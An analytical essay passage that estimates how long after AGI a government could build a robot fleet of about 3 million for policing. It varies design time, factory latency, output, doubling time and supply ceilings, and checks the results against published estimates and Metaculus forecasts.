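Davidson and Hadshar think resources probably won't limit a robot economy. In a footnote to *The industrial explosion*, they argue that resource bottlenecks have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. Economists have learned to distrust predictions that some essential resource is about to run out. The human body also shows that a capable "robot" can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, which are abundant. But Davidson and Hadshar call their view a guess and accept that resources could still be a bottleneck along the way.

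Binder tested part of this claim by raising the amount of equipment that mines need in his growth model. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. The copper content of ore, for example, has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. In his model this lengthens the economy's doubling time by only about a week, from 10.6 months to 10.8, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. This is probably an overestimate, since manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

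Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so to get dysprosium, miners have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of the other rare earths, which today's mining companies couldn't sell. Binder responds that a robot economy would mine dysprosium anyway and stockpile or discard what it didn't need. Getting 170 tonnes of dysprosium would mean mining roughly 9,000 to 17,000 tonnes of rare earths, 2 to 4 percent of what the world mined in 2024.

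Both arguments are convincing about the long run, but substitutes can take years to arrive. Synthetic rubber took the United States four years in the Second World War. A delay that long has little effect on economic growth over decades, but it could use up much of a five-year schedule for building a robot army.

AGI would shorten the gap by helping engineers design ferrite motors and gearboxes that are easier to make, though the new plants would still take time to build. China seems unlikely to face a delay of more than a few months unless it wanted very dexterous hands or tried to double output much faster than once a year. The United States could face almost no delay if it had Chinese supplies or a stockpile of heavy rare earths, but perhaps one to two years if China stopped selling and nobody had prepared. Starting to build the magnet plants on the day AGI arrived would remove most of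 that delay, because they would open at about the same time as the robot factories.

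## Which assumption moves the date most, and how wide is the range?

A magnet shortage might delay an American fleet by a year or two, and several other uncertainties could delay it by more. The central estimates so far are 18 months to design the robot, nine months to get factories running, initial output of 200,000 robots a year, a doubling time of one year and a target of 3 million robots. Together they give a lag of 5.8 years, compared with 5.3 years in the example that allowed only one year for design.

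In the table, one quantity varies at a time while the others stay at their central estimates. The results are illustrative calculations from the lag formula, not published forecasts.

| Quantity changed | Range | Shortest lag (years) | Longest lag (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design time, D, full range | 5 weeks to 10 years | 4.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Target fleet, N | 300,000 to 30 million | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
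| Starting output, P | 1 million to 50,000 a year | 3.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Design time, D, most likely range | 6 months to 4 years | 4.8 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Doubling time, T | 5 months to 2 years | 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Factory latency, L | 6 months to 2 years | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |

Design time moves the date most, mainly because nobody can rule out ten years. Over its most likely range it moves the date by 3.5 years, about as much as starting output or doubling time does. The target number of robots moves the date by 3.4 years for the United States alone, where it ranges from 300,000 to 6 million. Its effect looks larger when the range also covers China. Apart from the small chance of a very long design time, four of the five quantities matter about equally, so a forecast could still be wrong by years even if any one of them were known exactly.

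If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time, T, moves the date most. Doubling T adds 21 months to the lag, doubling the design time, D, adds 18, doubling N or halving P adds 11, and doubling L adds nine. Design time has a larger effect across the full range of plausible values because it is much less certain. The longest plausible D is about a hundred times the shortest, compared with less than five times for T.

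The target number of robots is as uncertain as design time, since both ranges span a factor of a hundred, but an error in the target moves the date less. Ten times as many robots need at most 3.3 more doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. Raising the target from 3 million to 30 million therefore adds 3.2 years when output doubles yearly. An error in design time shifts the date by the full length of the error, so if engineers needed 15 years instead of 18 months, the robot army would arrive 13.5 years later.

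Design and factory latency also set a minimum lag of 2.25 years under the central estimates, however short the doubling time. In the forum thread *Once robots can do physical jobs*, where readers discussed Todd's estimates, one commenter calculated that small robots could copy themselves every five weeks, because most manufacturing processes speed up as the machines shrink. Even at that speed, the lag would be 2.9 years, with the build-up taking only eight months of it.

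Binder also treats design as the main open question and estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that manufacturing robots at scale would take only a few years once people knew what to build.

### When the order changes

These results depend on factories starting with far fewer robots than they need. The doubling time would matter more than anything else if factories started from almost nothing and had to build a huge fleet, but it would hardly matter if existing factories could reach the target quickly. The next table shows how long the build-up takes at the two ends of the range for T.

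| Starting output (per year) | Target | Build-up if T is 5 months | Build-up if T is 2 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million drones | 3 million | 2.0 months | 2.2 months | 1 week |
| 1.2 million humanoids | 3 million | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| 200,000 humanoids | 3 million | 2.0 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 50,000 humanoids | 30 million | 4.2 years | 15.4 years | 11.3 years |

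The first row applies only if drones are enough, which assumes a ruler who is content to watch people and threaten to kill them. At the 2025 rate, the world's factories make 3 million drones in just over two months. No new factories would be needed, so almost all of the lag would be the time it takes to replace the pilots with AI and make the result reliable, which could be only months.

In the last row, changing the doubling time moves the date by more than 11 years, which is more than the full range for design time. That row might describe a country with one small humanoid maker and a population the size of China's. China itself is in a much better position, because its makers ship nearly all the world's humanoids.

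The second row uses Bank of America's forecast that humanoid shipments will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million a year by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, output would double about every 13 months. A government that started building in 2030 would finish a fleet of 3 million in about 17 months, if those robots could do the job and the government could take over the whole world's output and keep it doubling yearly.

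Market forecasts for humanoids have so far been too low. The research firm Omdia predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030 in *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024), but makers had roughly reached that yearly rate by the middle of 2026. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 humanoids from China that year, then doubled its forecast and had raised it again by June, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

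Bank of America's figure for 2030 is 32 times Omdia's. A build-up starting from Omdia's figure would take nearly six years. So a forecaster who used an old market report for P could get the date wrong by more than four years, even with the right doubling time and target.

### How a supply ceiling changes the date

The formula assumes output keeps doubling throughout the build-up, but a shortage of one part could stop that growth. Suppose gearbox supply stayed at its current level, enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Output would start at 200,000 a year, double yearly and reach that limit after 1.3 years, when the factories would have made about 430,000 robots. The remaining 2.57 million would take another 5.1 years at 500,000 a year. The build-up would take 6.5 years instead of 3.5.

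| Supply ceiling (humanoids a year) | Lag (years) |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million or more | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 6.4 |
| 500,000 | 8.7 |
| 210,000 | 16.5 |

A ceiling on output above about 2.3 million doesn't delay the fleet, because the fleet is complete before output reaches that level. The lowest figure is for robots whose hands need dozens of tiny gears. If the gear supply never grew beyond what suppliers can provide today, using such dexterous hands would delay the robot army by more than a decade.

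A fixed ceiling also makes the doubling time matter less and the target matter much more. With output capped at 500,000 robots a year, cutting the doubling time from one year to five months saves only about three months. But each extra 500,000 robots takes another year, so doubling the target from 3 million to 6 million would add six years, compared with 11 months when output can keep growing.

Wear makes this worse, because the largest fleet a country can keep is its yearly output multiplied by how many years each robot lasts. If it built 500,000 robots a year and each lasted three years, the fleet would stop growing at 1.5 million. Reaching 3 million at that rate would require robots that last at least six years.

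But a ceiling that never rises is unlikely, since Epoch AI expects gearbox output to at least quadruple by 2030. Suppose the ceiling was 500,000 when AGI arrived and doubled every two years. It would be 1.1 million by the time the factories opened, and robot output wouldn't reach it before the fleet was complete. If robot output doubled every five months, it would reach the ceiling after about 15 months, and the fleet would be about four months late. Shortages are therefore a serious threat to the date mainly if something stops suppliers from expanding, such as a war or an export ban.

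### Changing everything at once

Several estimates will probably be wrong at the same time. The next table combines moderate errors, then extreme ones.

| Case | D | L | P (robots a year) | T | N | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast | 5 weeks | 6 months | 1 million | 5 months | 300,000 | 0.8 |
| Moderately fast | 6 months | 6 months | 500,000 | 9 months | 3 million | 3.0 |
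| Central | 18 months | 9 months | 200,000 | 1 year | 3 million | 5.8 |
| Moderately slow | 3 years | 18 months | 100,000 | 18 months | 3 million | 10.3 |
| Extremely slow | 10 years | 2 years | 50,000 | 2 years | 30 million | 27.4 |

The moderate cases range from three years to a little over ten. They extend further above the central estimate than below it because a waiting time can't be negative but has no upper limit.

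Each extreme case requires five unusual things to happen together. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000. The extremely fast case also requires gearbox makers to have doubled their output before AGI arrives. That case is still worth taking seriously because the five quantities are related.

### Why the errors tend to go the same way

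If the quantities were unrelated, many of the errors would cancel out. Between the central case and the moderately slow one, design adds 1.5 years, doubling time 1.0, starting output 0.9 and factory latency 0.75. The usual way to combine independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.2 years, compared with the 4.6 years between the two cases in the table. The same calculation on the fast side gives 1.6 years. The moderate range would then be about four to eight years.

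The wider range, three to ten years, is probably closer to the truth. More capable AI would shorten the design work, plan the factories better and help suppliers fix production problems, so a forecaster who underestimates AI will tend to overestimate D, L and T together. Kokotajlo's superintelligence guess is an extreme example, since its short timeline comes almost entirely from one assumption about how much better the AI is than Elon Musk.

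Another commenter in the forum thread went further and argued that once a superintelligence runs the whole process, the slowest case should be about five times human production rates. The fastest case would depend on the laws of physics and biology, and the commenter gave speculative nanotechnology as an example. Nobody has evidence that could put a date on the fastest case, but accepting this one belief about superintelligence can move a forecast from the middle of the range to its edge.

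The robot's hardware requirements also link the three quantities. If restraining people turned out to require very dexterous hands, engineers would need longer to design them (raising D), few existing production lines could make them (lowering P), and the supply of small gears would slow growth (lengthening T). If simple grippers were good enough, all three would move the other way.

Some links work in the opposite direction and should narrow the range a little, though probably not enough to cancel the effect of AI capability. Doubling output is easier from a small base than from a large one, so a low P may come with a short T. A ruler who rushed an unreliable robot into production would shorten D but might need a larger fleet.

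### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one doubling time for the whole build-up. Cheaper production could shorten the later doublings, as learning does in *The industrial explosion*, but growth could also slow as the factories got bigger. Suppose the first doubling took six months and each one after that took three months longer than the last. Building 3 million robots would take 2.9 years. Someone who assumed every doubling would take six months, like the first, would forecast 2.2 years, about eight months too early.

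Robots could also build homes, cook, clean and drive. Binder calculates that bringing everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If only one robot in five went to the police, starting output would in effect fall from 200,000 to 40,000, and the lag would lengthen to eight years.

A ruler has a military reason not to spend too much output on control at home, because that output can't go into new factories. Binder gives the example of two equal countries, one that reinvests everything it makes and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. But a large country could probably afford the $90 billion for 3 million robots without falling far behind.

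The formula's largest omission is political. It counts time from the arrival of AGI and assumes that somebody wants the robots from that day on. A legislature might forbid them, or the ruler might have no interest in them. One participant in the forum thread thought the American and Chinese governments might deliberately slow the pace of change if they could keep AGI from spreading to others.

Binder doubts that a ban on robots would last. If one American state banned them, the factories would move to another, and a country that allowed them would soon be vastly richer than its neighbours. This is a good argument about factory robots, but it is weaker for police robots, because a country doesn't get rich by replacing its police, and voters could welcome robots in factories but still refuse to be policed by them.

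Even so, a ban on police robots alone would give less protection each year. Once civilian factories were making 2 million capable robots a year, a ruler who overturned the ban would need about a year to build a fleet of 3 million, plus time to adapt the design and retrain the robots. The ban would have delayed the robot army but left people with much less warning before it was ready.

### How other estimates compare

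Binder has published the most detailed sensitivity analysis, though it covers only how fast an automated economy could grow. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from an economy that doubles in 10.6 months and changes one cost or delay at a time. Making robots and computing ten times more expensive lengthens the doubling time to 18 months. If buildings came into use an average of two years after the economy paid for them, the doubling time would be about 17 months. The effect would be similar if mines and oil wells needed five times as much equipment. The doubling time would reach four years only if they needed 20 times as much.

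If robot output doubled at the same rate as the economy, the tenfold increase in cost would add about 15 months to the build-up, a small delay for such a large error. This suggests that the doubling time is less uncertain than the design time, provided that robots can do the work.

Epoch AI considers output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years after a jump in demand, which implies a somewhat shorter build-up than the central case. If output stayed at 200,000 in the first year, while companies built factories, and then grew steadily, the three-millionth robot would appear 3.2 to 3.7 years after the jump. Factory latency and build-up take 4.3 years in the central case. However, Epoch's figures are totals for the whole world.

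In Todd's slow case, production might take 20 to 30 years to grow from about 10,000 robots a year to a billion. That is between 16 and 17 doublings, or one every 14 to 22 months. At those rates, going from 200,000 robots a year to a fleet of 3 million takes only four to five years. An army needs far fewer robots than the world economy does, so it could be complete long before most people had a robot at work.

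*AI 2027* is faster than the central case, going from superintelligence to 3 million robots in about 15 months. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* thought its authors expected events to go perhaps two to four times slower than in that scenario, which would mean two and a half to five years for the robots. That range has a different starting point, so it only roughly supports the estimate of 5.8 years from AGI.

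### What forecasters are betting on

When Epoch AI published its production estimates, it also worked with Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, to release a set of questions about robots. The table shows early December 2026 forecasts from *Questions by exmateriae*, a Metaculus list of questions by one of the site's expert forecasters.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
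| Will any country's armed forces deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| When will robots first be able to build a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
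| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |

The question about a million ground robots is the most useful check on the doubling time, T. Ukraine deployed 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. Doubling every year would bring that to 480,000 in 2030, and reaching a million by then would take a doubling every nine and a half months. The forecasters give a one in four chance of reaching a million, which fits a central estimate of one year for T, although the war could end and demand could fall as a result. Most of these machines are remotely controlled and much simpler than a robot that could make an arrest.

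Five thousand quadrupeds is less than 0.2 percent of a fleet of 3 million. In June 2026, 46 forecasters on the same Metaculus question put the chance at 40 percent, so forecasters have become slightly more confident. The arguments listed against it include mud, which wouldn't hinder a robot patrolling a city.

If there is an 80 percent chance of a $500 billion project, money may not be scarce even without AGI. That sum would pay for 3 million robots more than five times over at Binder's price. Such a project could raise P well above 200,000 before any ruler decided to build an army.

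For design time, the closest Metaculus question is about when commercially available robots will be able to assemble a PC unaided. In June 2026, 19 forecasters expected this in August 2030. Assembling a PC takes millimetre precision, but the parts are standard and don't resist. If the forecasters are right about both the PC and the house, robots will have much of the dexterity a police robot needs by 2032, and an AGI that arrived then would have less left to design.

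Predictions of this kind can change quickly. Another Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn from video will sell for less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast probability rose from 45 percent in October 2025 to 74 percent in July 2026.

The spread within a single question is also wide. In 2024, a Metaculus question asked how many humanoids companies would sell worldwide for housework before 2031. The median was 4.7 million, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 1.6 million to 11.3 million. The top of that range is seven times the bottom, or just under three doublings. If the number of household robots doubled every year, that gap would mean a difference of less than three years in when they reached a given number. By October 2025, the median on a later version of the question had fallen to 3.5 million.

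For drones, the best guide is a 2025 Metaculus question about when a member of the G20, a group of large economies, will field lethal weapons that act without any human control. In August 2025, the median prediction was May 2031, and the middle half of predictions ran from April 2029 to July 2037. Only 17 people had answered, but the eight-year range still shows how much uncertainty remains about software and politics, even for a machine that can already be manufactured.

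None of these questions is conditional on AGI having arrived, so the answers combine the chance of AGI with the speed of everything that follows it. They are more useful for checking P and T than for estimating the lag.

### From lags to dates

Giving a calendar date requires an assumption about when AGI arrives. The next table uses the start of 2030 and the start of 2036 as examples, not predictions.

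| Case | Lag (years) | AGI at the start of 2030 | AGI at the start of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast | 0.8 | late 2030 | late 2036 |
| Moderately fast | 3.0 | early 2033 | early 2039 |
| Central | 5.8 | autumn 2035 | autumn 2041 |
| Moderately slow | 10.3 | spring 2040 | spring 2046 |
| Extremely slow | 27.4 | 2057 | 2063 |

Binder argues that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption are negligible by comparison. He is mostly right about the calendar date, since a 20-year gap is much wider than the seven years between the moderate cases. The lag still matters to a legislature, which may need to know how long it has left to act once it learns that AGI has arrived.

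The last column probably puts the dates too late, because it adds the same lag to a later start even though robot makers will make progress between 2030 and 2036. By 2036, engineers might need only six months to adapt an existing robot, and factories might already be making 2 million capable humanoids a year. With nine months of factory latency and yearly doubling, the lag would be 2.3 years and the fleet would be complete in spring 2038. That is only two and a half years later than in the central case for 2030, even though AGI would arrive six years later.
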